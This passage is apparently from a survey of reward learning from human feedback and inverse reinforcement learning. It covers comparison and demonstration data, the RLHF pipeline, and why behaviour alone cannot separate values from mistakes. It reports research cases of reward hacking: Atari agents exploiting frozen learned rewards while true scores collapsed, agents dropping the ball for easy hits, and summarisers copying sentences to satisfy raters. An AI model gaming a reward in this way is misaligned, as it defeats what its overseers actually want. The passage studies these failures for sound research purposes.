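The formula for P assumes that a rater adds up the rewards within each clip and compares the totals. It assumes she doesn't discount later rewards, so the timing of events within a clip doesn't matter, and that she ignores what would happen after the clip ends. If a clip shows a car speeding towards a wall and stops just before the crash, under this assumption she doesn't count the crash against it.

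Christiano and colleagues encouraged this way of judging by telling contractors to choose the clip in which "better things happen", consider only what they saw, and ignore how the agent had got into its situation. But the contractors seem to have looked ahead anyway. In Enduro, they tended to favour any progress towards overtaking a car, although the game gives points only for overtaking. That helped, because an agent trained on the score alone rarely overtook a car by chance.

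The learned reward can also go wrong when raters look ahead. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found that their annotator preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. The resulting rewards trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour. If a rater likes a clip for what it might lead to, a model that sums rewards credits the clip itself, and the agent can earn that reward repeatedly without ever reaching the outcome the rater expected. A rival model from 2022 assumes that raters judge regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available.

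### Combining demonstrations and comparisons

Another weakness of comparisons is that people can only judge what the agent happens to do. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game where an explorer must cross many dangerous rooms before scoring much, an untrained agent does almost nothing worth comparing. Ibarz and colleagues therefore gave their agent a few games played by an expert tester. The agent first learned to imitate these games, then trained on a reward fitted to comparisons, with an added term that kept favouring the expert's actions. In some runs, the researchers also used the demonstrations to train the reward function, by having a program pair clips of the expert with clips of the early agent and mark the expert's as better.

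In seven of nine Atari games, about 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level, and without them the agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. In Enduro, however, the agent did better without demonstrations, reaching about 1,600 points rather than about 1,200. The expert was rather poor at that game, averaging 641. In Montezuma's Revenge the expert averaged 33,220 points, but the agent reached only about 3,000 even with the full 6,800 comparisons.

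Most of these comparisons came from a program that read the true score. This made it possible to check the learned reward, but it also removed useful noise. A program that never errs gives the same label to 10 points against 11 as to 10 against 100, so the sizes of rewards have to be inferred from chains of comparisons. Real annotators mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs. In three games, agents trained on their labels did clearly worse than agents trained on the program's, partly because the annotators wanted something different from the score. In Montezuma's Revenge the annotator punished deaths, which the score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout the annotator cared most about hitting the ball, so the agent could sometimes earn more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit at the restart.

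Ibarz and colleagues also froze reward functions from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the real score collapsed. When annotators kept labelling during training, the exploits did not persist, because annotators could mark them down as soon as they appeared.

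Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, combined the two kinds of data differently. Their method, T-REX, takes mediocre demonstrations ranked from worst to best and learns a reward that explains the ranking. It cuts the demonstrations into short pieces, assumes that a piece of a better demonstration is better than a piece of a worse one, and minimises the same loss as Christiano and colleagues. A reward of zero everywhere, which was a problem for Ng and Russell, cannot explain the ranking because it scores every demonstration equally. If the learned reward captures what improves from the worst demonstration to the best, an agent can keep improving in the same way and outperform them all.

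T-REX learned from 12 demonstrations per game, produced by partly trained agents, and beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. It scored 221 in Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 32, and 32,346 in Q\*bert, where the best scored 800. In some games even the best demonstration was weak, since the expert in the earlier Atari work averaged 89,210 at Q\*bert. In Hero, T-REX scored zero, although the best demonstration had scored 13,235.

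The agent did very well at Q\*bert with a learned reward that was partly wrong, and its high score alone would not have revealed this. When Brown and colleagues compared the learned reward with the true score on new games, the two matched poorly. The agent had found a repeatable trick that none of the demonstrations contained, luring an enemy into jumping off the edge.

The main results also relied on rankings by true score. Rankings from paid online workers agreed with the true order on only 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. Using these rankings, T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games.

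### The language-model pipeline

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models. They started from the 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2 and asked people to choose the best of four continuations. With about 5,000 such choices, they trained it to continue stories in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, and people preferred its continuations to the original model's at least 86% of the time.

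The method worked less well for summaries. After training on 60,000 human choices, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the article. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. When the researchers judged summaries of Reddit posts themselves, they picked the same best option out of four as the hired raters 46% of the time, while they agreed with one another about 60% of the time. The reward function may have accurately learned the shortcut that the raters used.

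Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained and monitored their raters much more closely, until raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time. They also began with supervised fine-tuning on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. After 64,832 comparisons and reinforcement learning, people preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the improvement came from longer summaries, but people still preferred those of a larger model trained with feedback about 65% of the time after a correction for length.

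Ouyang and colleagues applied the same method to general instructions in 2022, and it became the standard pipeline. In the formulas below, x is a prompt, y is an answer, π is the policy, and π_ref is the reference policy, here the model produced by the first stage.

| Stage | Data | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 13,000 prompts with answers written by contractors | Raises log π(y given x) for the written answers |
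| Reward model | Contractors' rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts | Lowers −log σ(r(x, preferred y) − r(x, other y)), where σ is the logistic function |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,000 prompts with no human labels | Raises the average of r(x, y) − λ log(π(y given x) / π_ref(y given x)) |

The subtracted term in the last row is the KL penalty, which Ouyang and colleagues weight with a β. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's answers, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Stiennon and colleagues said the penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps it near the sort of text on which the reward model was trained. In Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks, raters judged only the style, and the penalty kept the text coherent, which the reward would otherwise have had to do.

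The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form. For a single prompt, we maximise Σ π(y)[r(y) − λ log(π(y)/π_ref(y))] while the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative to zero with a multiplier η, as in the maximum-entropy derivation, gives r(y) − λ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − λ + η = 0, and therefore

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/λ).

This is the Boltzmann rule again, with 1/λ in place of β and the reference policy as a starting weight. Direct preference optimization (2023) uses this formula to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

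λ determines how much a small difference in reward matters. Suppose the reference policy finds two answers equally likely, and their rewards differ by 1. At β = 1, raters would pick the better one 73% of the time. With λ at 0.5, the trained policy favours it by about 7 to 1, and with λ at 0.1, by about 22,000 to 1. When λ is small, a slight preference among the raters, or a slight error in the reward model, can therefore make the chatbot choose one answer almost every time.

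The penalty matters more because the pipeline relies less on fresh human judgement than the Atari work did. Ouyang and colleagues could repeat the last two stages with new comparisons, but most of their comparisons used outputs from the supervised models, and only some used outputs from models already trained with reinforcement learning. Ziegler and colleagues had found that, 71% of the time, raters preferred summaries from a model trained with continuing feedback to those from a model whose feedback all came at the start.

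The pipeline still worked very well. People preferred the answers of Ouyang and colleagues' largest model to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and to those of a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning about 73% of the time. In tasks such as summarising, where every fact should come from the given text, Ouyang and colleagues' model made things up in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Reinforcement learning made the models worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, but the researchers largely repaired this by mixing in further training on ordinary text.

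The first stage of the pipeline uses demonstrations but does not infer a reward from them. An IRL algorithm would search for a reward that makes a contractor's answer better than the others she could have written, whereas supervised fine-tuning only makes her answer more probable, token by token. Stiennon and colleagues objected that this training does not distinguish an important error, such as an invented fact, from an unimportant one, such as the wrong choice between two synonyms. It also teaches the model to imitate bad demonstrations along with good ones. The demonstrations still influence the later stages, since both the policy and the reward model start from the fine-tuned model, and the KL penalty keeps the policy close to it. But the reward model learns from the comparisons which answers are better.

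## 2015 to 2019: whether behaviour can separate values from mistakes

An inferred reward can help a machine outperform the person it learned from, but the machine first has to know which parts of that person's behaviour were mistakes. The Boltzmann rule treats mistakes as random. Between 2015 and 2019, several researchers asked what happens when people make systematic mistakes, and whether more data would reveal them.

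### Perfect prediction

Paul Christiano, who also led the backflip experiment, put the question in an extreme form in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). Suppose we have unlimited computing power and a lookup table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations, including her answers to any question we might ask. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what she wants. Christiano called this the "easy" problem because it removes every difficulty about data and computation, but he thought it was still wide open.

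A chess player might keep losing her queen to the same trap. The table predicts each of these losses, and a program that follows it plays exactly as well as she does. To play better on her behalf, the program has to treat winning as her goal and the lost queens as mistakes. The table can't show that they are mistakes, because the same entries would fit a player who enjoys losing her queen. Asking her doesn't settle it. The table already predicts that she would say she wants to win, and we still have to decide how far to trust what people say about their own wishes.

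Christiano argued that making a model of a person more accurate, which is how engineers usually improve a model, leads at best to perfect mimicry. Any improvement on the person has to come from the error model, the part that describes how she falls short of her goals. Engineers can't use accuracy to check whether the error model is right, because a wrong one combined with a suitably wrong reward predicts the same behaviour. He also doubted that science would supply the answer, because he thought a principled account of what the human brain is optimising would most likely point to something like reproductive success, which isn't what anyone hopes to learn.

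### How ordinary behaviour misleads

The behavioural model can be wrong about more than human error. In *Model misspecification and inverse reinforcement learning* (2017), Steinhardt and Evans collected cases in which an observer misjudges what a person can do, what she knows or what she is planning.

If the observer wrongly thinks that someone could have taken an action, he may conclude that she strongly wanted to avoid it. It can even be unclear what counts as an action. A pilot who is attacked in the cockpit may hit back by reflex, and if software labels this as an ordinary choice, it treats the reflex as evidence of the pilot's values.

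An observer can just as easily be wrong about what a person knows. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes she knew the opening hours will infer that she likes walking. If someone takes a drug that doesn't work, she may believe it does, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects. An algorithm that watches a forgetful person reset her passwords every week could infer that she enjoys resetting them.

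Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. Doing the work carries a penalty of 1, finishing earns an unknown reward R, and each day's delay adds a small penalty. A rational person would do the work on the first day or never, but Alice does it on the last day. Steinhardt and Evans inferred R under two models of her behaviour. The first assumed that she was optimal apart from Boltzmann noise. After six days of delay, it gave a very high probability that R was below 1, meaning that Alice didn't care enough about the task to do it. When she finished on the ninth day, the estimate jumped back almost to where it had started, because the model could explain the whole sequence only as very noisy behaviour. The second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which people give too much weight to the immediate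 future, and inference with it never confidently concluded that Alice didn't care.

The first model's mistake was temporary, but a helpful assistant that acted on day six might have cancelled her reminders.

Long-term plans make it even harder to notice a wrong reward. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes she enjoys boring work predicts her correctly on 99% of days. A model that includes the goal could reach 100%, but any small flaw in it might bring its accuracy below 99%, and training for accuracy would then favour the wrong explanation. Records that leave out the goal make this worse. A website may have logs of a student reading course notes every night, but no record of the exam she was studying for.

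One could reply that the details of how she studies would reveal her purpose. Steinhardt and Evans thought this reasonable, but pointed to a precedent for doubting it. Linguists had good reasons to think sentences have a tree-like structure, yet the models that best predicted the next word had treated text as a flat sequence.

### Any behaviour fits any reward

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) proved a formal version of Christiano's worry. It models a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner therefore contains all the person's skill, ignorance and bias. The observer sees only the policy π, and a pair (p, R) is compatible with it if p(R) = π.

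The theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. The one-line proof uses a planner that returns that policy whatever reward it receives. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. Mindermann and Armstrong combined this with an earlier result about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy a machine follows, there is some reward function on which it falls short of the best possible return by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

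This ambiguity is worse than the ones Ng and Russell found. Their observer knew that the agent was optimal and could narrow down the reward by watching it in new environments. If the planner is also unknown, new environments may not help, because an odd enough planner can account for whatever the agent does there.

Mindermann and Armstrong showed that preferring simpler explanations, the usual remedy for results of this kind, doesn't exclude a planner that returns one fixed policy regardless of the reward, even though such a planner seems contrived. They measured the complexity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and looked at three degenerate pairs that reproduce any policy.

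| Planner | Reward | What a machine optimising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and returns the observed policy | Zero everywhere | Anything, since all behaviour scores the same |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what the person does in that situation, 0 for anything else | Copy the person, mistakes included |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what the person does, 0 for anything else | Anything except what the person would do |

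Suppose the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour is a million characters long. Any program that produces a compatible planner and reward can be turned into a program for her behaviour by adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward. So no compatible pair can have a program much shorter than a million characters. Each pair in the table needs only the million characters for her behaviour and a few lines of wrapping, which puts all three close to the minimum. (This assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair has the one-character name "0".)

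The true pair is probably much longer, because it has to specify how far each choice falls short of what the person wants, and human biases are detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and change their minds when someone argues with them.

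Mindermann and Armstrong presented this last part as a conjecture, and it could be false. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might use something like her real goals and biases, since those produce the behaviour. The true pair would then be about as simple as the pairs in the table.

Even then, we could reverse both the planner and the reward in any compatible pair to get another compatible pair. The new planner works against the reward it receives, and the new reward is the negative of the old one, so the behaviour is the same. "Minimise" takes no more characters to write than "maximise", and a list of numbers is about as long with its signs flipped, so simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer the original. In physics, two minus signs that cancel would be harmless, because scientists use the whole theory to make predictions. They matter in reward learning because the engineer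 discards the planner and gives the machine only the reward.

Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't help, as Mindermann and Armstrong showed in an appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

### The perverse rater

The same argument applies to comparisons. When a rater prefers answer A, she may be a sound judge who values A more, or a perverse judge who values B more and reliably picks the answer she likes less. The Bradley–Terry model can give both judges the same choice probabilities, because it uses only the product of β and the gap in reward, and reversing the sign of both leaves that product unchanged. Any reward function with a positive β therefore fits a set of comparisons exactly as well as its negative does with a negative β. An observer who started with equal odds on the two signs and no other view about which answers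 are good would still estimate the average gap as zero after a million comparisons.

Engineers avoid this by assuming that β is positive, which is sensible because nobody thinks raters always choose against their own preferences. But a rater can judge most answers well and still make the same mistake about one kind of answer. If she always picks the more confident of two medical answers, she may value confidence, or she may value accuracy and take confidence as a sign of it. Neither a positive β nor more comparisons of the same kind can show which is true.

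### Assumptions from outside the data

People often work out what others want, and they often agree on the answer. Mindermann and Armstrong concluded that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They called these assumptions normative because they include views about what counts as reasonable behaviour, and compared the problem to David Hume's argument that no statement about what is implies a statement about what ought to be. They hoped that a few normative assumptions, combined with data, would be enough to infer what people want.

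Another possible source of evidence is the process behind the behaviour. In Mindermann and Armstrong's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, Bob has been playing very confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and call because, given the odds, she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and call because his confidence makes her think he has the better cards. These opposite goals lead to the same action. If we could see that her decision used only her cards and the board, we would know that she wanted the money. But we would first have to know which parts of her brain represent the cards, and that also requires assumptions.

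Simple assumptions may be good enough in narrow domains. Christiano accepted that people behave roughly rationally in some settings and thought IRL could work for driving from one place to another, but he doubted it would work for designing a city or running a company. This fits the successes in the earlier sections, because the taxi drivers and map users were mostly trying to get somewhere and knew the roads.

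Even so, the Boltzmann rule handles repeated mistakes badly. Suppose a driver would be better off by 1 on the main road, but takes the back road ten mornings in a row out of habit. With β = 1, each of those choices is e times as likely under the wrong reward, where the back road is better by 1, as under the right one. After ten mornings, the evidence favours the wrong reward by e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1. In a 2020 interview with Daniel Filan, Rohin Shah mostly agreed that the rule is a reasonable default, because it gives every action some probability and better actions more. But if someone makes the same mistake every time, he said, the rule has to treat it as chance, like a coin that keeps landing tails, so an observer will conclude instead that the person wanted the result.

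### Learning the biases

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data, using a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Because the network is differentiable, they could also infer the demonstrator's reward function by holding the planner fixed and adjusting the reward until the network's policy matched the demonstrator's.

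The theorem rules this out without further assumptions, so the researchers assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way on all similar maps. Each version of their method added a second assumption. In one, they knew the true reward for some tasks, so they could learn the planner there and use it elsewhere. In the other, they assumed the demonstrator was close to optimal, so they first trained the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the reward together to fit the real demonstrations.

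The demonstrators were simulated agents on random 14-by-14 grids, each with a positive or negative reward on seven squares. One agent was optimal. The others were two kinds of hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, and agents that were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each of the six also had a version with Boltzmann noise. The researchers gave the method 8,000 demonstrations. In the first version of the method, 7,000 of these came with known rewards and 1,000 did not. The researchers then planned optimally for the inferred reward and measured how much of the maximum true reward the plan earned. They also tested how well each combination of planner and reward predicted the demonstrator's actions after the walls had moved.

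| Model of the demonstrator | Reward earned, average of 12 demonstrators | Reward earned, optimal demonstrator | Actions predicted, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Network learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Network trained to be optimal, then adjusted with the reward | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
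| Network and reward learned together from scratch | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact planning algorithm in place of the network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

On average, learning the bias beat assuming the wrong one. Learning from scratch gave the best predictions in the table but a nearly useless reward, as Christiano's argument would lead us to expect. Shah explained to Filan that the planner and the reward together produce the right behaviour, but the reward on its own is more or less arbitrary, and an arbitrary reward earns about zero on these maps.

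The exact algorithm made the worst predictions but recovered the best reward from the optimal demonstrator. It also did better than either learned planner on all five biased demonstrators without noise, scoring between 87.5% and 98.9%, although it made no allowance for their biases. Shah and colleagues suggested that assuming optimality can work so well on these maps because a demonstrator that ends up at the best square shows the observer where that square is, and a machine can do well by going there and staying. This makes the maps a rather lenient test of bias. However, the exact algorithm's score fell to 8.7% for the demonstrator whose only flaw was Boltzmann noise.

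Shah and colleagues concluded that learning biases helped, but by less than was lost by replacing exact planning with a neural network. Better networks could reduce that loss. The assumption that people plan in the same way across tasks may be harder to defend, since someone who drives carefully can still be very bad at estimating deadlines.

### A person who teaches

Two other proposals treated the reward as uncertain and what people do as evidence about it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) modelled the problem as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. If she wants coffee in the morning, the robot should want her to have coffee rather than want coffee for itself, and it should get better at helping as it learns what she likes.

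Both players gain when the robot learns, so the person has a reason to teach it. Ordinary IRL assumes that she acts as she would if the robot weren't watching. But making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do when someone leaves the pot on the hotplate.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed with a small example that a good teacher should sometimes do worse at the task. A person makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If θ is 0.49, so that she slightly prefers staples, the results are as follows.

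| The person makes | Worth to her | A robot that assumes she is simply maximising then makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51.00 |

She gives up 0.02 on her own turn to gain 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). If she were maximising just the value of her own two items, she would do this only when θ is exactly 0.5. People who use an IRL algorithm that assumes expert demonstrations therefore have a reason to violate that assumption.

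The researchers also compared the two kinds of demonstration in a simulated navigation task, with 500 randomly chosen rewards. The expert demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there. The teaching demonstration also visited other good spots, and the robot did significantly better after seeing it. The robot learned most when it assumed a moderate β. At β = 0 it treats behaviour as unrelated to preferences, and when β is very high, it predicts exactly the same path for many different rewards.

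No people took part in this experiment, and the best joint strategy was derived by assuming that the two players can agree on it beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues said that nobody can program a person to follow her half. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found an exponentially faster way to solve the game that also allows the person to be less than rational, though the designer still has to choose a model of how she acts.

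### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applied the same idea to reward functions that engineers write by hand. In its example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly, keeping to dirt paths and off the grass. There is no lava where she tests the robot, so she doesn't think to include a sensible penalty for it. A robot that optimises this reward function as written may drive into lava when it first encounters it.

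The proposal is to treat the written reward as a choice the engineer made while thinking about the training environment. Its probability follows the Boltzmann rule:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × the true reward that a robot following the written one would earn in training).

Bayes' theorem then gives a distribution over true rewards. There was no lava in training, so a true reward with a large penalty for lava explains the engineer's choice exactly as well as one with no penalty. The robot can therefore learn that the written reward is no guide to lava, but not that lava is bad.

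Whether this helps depends on how the robot plans. Suppose it considers rewards of −10, 0 and 10 for crossing lava equally likely. The average is zero, so a robot that maximises expected reward drives through the lava, just as it would if it were certain that lava didn't matter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot plan for the worst reward among a sample of plausible ones, and it went round the lava.

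The method also worked when two sensors gave matching readings in training but different ones for lava, which one identified as grass and the other as the target. The literal robot could head for the lava, while the cautious one chose a target that both sensors identified as a target. In a harder test, with no lava detector and only 50 raw measurements for each square, the cautious robot still avoided lava better than the literal one. All the methods struggled more when the engineer built her reward on a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and targets, since it could easily label lava as a target.

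A robot this cautious avoids everything unfamiliar, including, in the researchers' example, a giant pot of gold. Planning for the worst case also requires choosing which reward counts as zero. In ordinary planning, adding a constant to every option's reward changes nothing, but here it can change which option looks safe. The researchers got the best results by treating the average outcome in training as zero, and expected the right choice to vary from case to case. They thought the more useful next step would be to have the robot ask the engineer about lava.

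### When the uncertainty is wrong

In both proposals, the robot is unsure about the reward but assumes a fixed model of how the person's behaviour depends on it. The robot considers only the rewards its designer included, and the behavioural model determines how observations narrow them down. If that model treats the habitual driver's ten mornings as real choices, the robot becomes confident in the wrong reward. Theorems from 2021 onwards show how much error of this kind an observer can tolerate.

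The prior, meaning the robot's starting beliefs about which rewards are possible, matters just as much. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that inverse reward design can't be expected to work unless the prior gives some probability to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. If the robot describes terrain by the red, green and blue in its camera image, for example, and the reward must be a weighted sum of the three, probably no choice of weights describes what the engineer wants. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, showed that if a robot's model of preferences leaves out something the person cares about, the robot may go on making bad choices indefinitely, however long it watches her.

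A robot can also learn the wrong reward by assuming that someone is teaching it when she is only going about her business. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines this mistake. Suppose a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement, and thinks it equally likely that grass is allowed or forbidden. If grass is allowed, a literal person, who just wants to get to her destination, uses the grass half the time and the pavement half the time, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. When the robot sees someone use the pavement, it puts the probability that grass is forbidden at two-thirds if it assumes that she is literal, but becomes certain that grass is forbidden if it assumes that she is teaching. A literal person who is happy for robots to walk on the grass will therefore mislead a robot that assumes she is teaching half the time.

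Assuming a literal person is the safer mistake in general. Write U(person, robot) for the pair's shared payoff, where a literal robot is one that responds as well as possible to a literal person, and a teaching robot is one that does so to a teacher. Then

U(teacher, teaching robot) ≥ U(teacher, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, teaching robot).

The first inequality holds because the teaching robot is the best response to a teacher. The second holds because a teacher, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person. A teacher with a literal robot therefore does at least as well as a literal person with a teaching robot.

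Milli and Dragan tested this on data from an earlier experiment, in which 60 people steered through grids with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or lost them two points. Some participants earned points only for their own route. Others knew that another person would learn from their route, and that they would be paid for the learner's points too. As the theory predicts, the robot that expected teaching did worse with people who were not trying to teach than the literal robot did with people who were. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the robot that expected teaching when people were trying to teach, although that difference was not statistically significant.

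The teaching model was good by the usual standards. It came from cognitive science, the researchers who ran the experiment had fitted it to the participants, and it predicted the teachers' behaviour better than the literal model did. But people varied, and the teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of those asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the accuracy of the robot using the teaching model fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while that of the robot using the literal model hardly changed. At 90%, the first robot would still have beaten the second, so real teachers must have departed from the teaching model in other ways that nobody had identified.

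Giving the robot a more accurate model of the teachers made no difference. Milli and Dragan proved that it can even make the robot's inferences worse, and their example can be retold with routes. Three people have goal 1, and two of them take route A and one takes route B. Six people have goal 2, and two of them take route B and four take route C. One model matches these proportions exactly. A second model wrongly predicts that two-thirds of the people with goal 2 take route B, which makes the observed behaviour only a quarter as probable. Yet if an observer thinks the two goals are equally common, the wrong model gives the nine people's true goals a joint probability of 4/27, compared with 1/8 under the accurate model. The wrong model does better because its error partly offsets the observer's mistake about the goals, since goal 2 is really twice as common as goal 1. If the observer knew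 that, the accurate model would do better. An engineer who improves one part of a behavioural model while another part is still wrong can therefore get a worse estimate of what people want.

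## 2020: one choice model for demonstrations and comparisons

By 2020, researchers were inferring rewards from demonstrations, comparisons, hand-written reward functions and other things people do, usually with a separate formula for each. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, pointed out that one formula covers most of them if we treat what the person does as a choice from a set of options. The person may not think of it as a choice, and there may be no explicit list of options, which is why the title includes "implicit".

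### From a choice to a reward

To use the formula, an engineer has to specify a choice set and a grounding function, ψ. The choice set contains the options from which the person is assumed to have chosen. The grounding function translates these options into trajectories, or courses of events, because a reward function scores only trajectories. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, the sentence "Do not go over the water" has no reward itself, but a grounding function can map it to all the routes that stay off the water.

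The person is then assumed to follow the Boltzmann rule:

P(c | r) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′))), with the sum running over all options c′ in the choice set.

Here r(ψ(c)) is the total reward of the trajectory that option c stands for. If an option stands for many trajectories, as the sentence about water does, r(ψ(c)) is their average reward.

For a demonstration, the choice set is every trajectory the person could have produced. A demonstration is already a trajectory, so ψ leaves it unchanged, and the probability of demonstrating ξ is

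P(ξ) = exp(β r(ξ)) / Σ exp(β r(ξ′)), with the sum running over all possible trajectories ξ′.

With β absorbed into the size of the reward, this is the likelihood that Ziebart and colleagues used for taxi routes in 2008.

For a comparison, the choice set contains only the two trajectories that the rater sees, and ψ again changes nothing:

P(ξ₁ over ξ₂) = exp(β r(ξ₁)) / (exp(β r(ξ₁)) + exp(β r(ξ₂))).

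Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(β r(ξ₁)) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(ξ₁) − r(ξ₂)))), which is the Bradley–Terry model. The standard likelihoods for IRL and RLHF therefore differ only in which options appear in the denominator.

The formula for demonstrations assumes that a person can choose a whole trajectory in advance. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, note that this is impossible when chance affects what happens, because each action depends on how the last one turned out. They instead treat a demonstration as a series of choices between actions, using the soft Q-function from the maximum-causal-entropy model. A written response doesn't have this problem, because the writer chooses every word.

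### Three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, X, Y and Z, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and β is 1.

| Response | Reward | exp(reward) | Probability that a writer produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 |
| Y | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 |
| Z | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 |

The exponentials add up to 11.107, and each option's probability is its exponential divided by that total. A rater who compares X with Y picks X with probability 7.389 / (7.389 + 2.718), or 73.1%.

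We could have predicted this figure from demonstrations alone. Among demonstrations that are either X or Y, the proportion that are X is 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.245), which is also 73.1%. The two figures must agree because the probabilities of X and Y share the denominator 11.107, which cancels. We can also predict demonstrations from comparisons. If raters prefer X to Y by 2.718 to 1, and Y to Z by the same odds, then under this model writers should produce X, Y and Z in the ratio 7.389 to 2.718 to 1. An engineer with plenty of comparisons could therefore test the model by collecting a few demonstrations.

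As with any Boltzmann choice, the 66.5% and the 73.1% stay the same if we add 5 to every reward, or if we halve the rewards and double β. We therefore can't determine the reward's zero point or the size of β from demonstrations, even if we add comparisons.

### What the agreement depends on

The two kinds of data agree only if β is the same for both tasks. Writing a good response is often harder than recognising one, so β may well be lower for writers. If it is 0.5, they produce X, Y and Z with probabilities of 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. We would expect from these probabilities that raters prefer X to Y only 62% of the time, but raters with a β of 1 do so 73% of the time. An engineer who assumes that β is 1 for everyone will infer a reward gap of 0.5 between X and Y from the writers and a gap of 1 from the raters, and may wrongly conclude that the two groups want different things.

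The engineer also has to know what options each person chose from. A rater picks from options shown on her screen, but the engineer can't see which options a writer considered.

Finally, the odds between X and Y must not depend on whether Z is available. This property, called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, is why the formula goes wrong when we add a copy of a response with one comma changed. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested whether people's choices have this property by asking 77 people online to pick a route around an obstacle on a grid. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. Another group had the same route on the left but three similar ones on the right, and 41% of them went left. The Boltzmann rule predicted 23%, and Bobu and colleagues' own model, which counts similar routes as roughly one option, predicted 47.5%. The result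 differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from their model's, though only 37 people saw the larger set.

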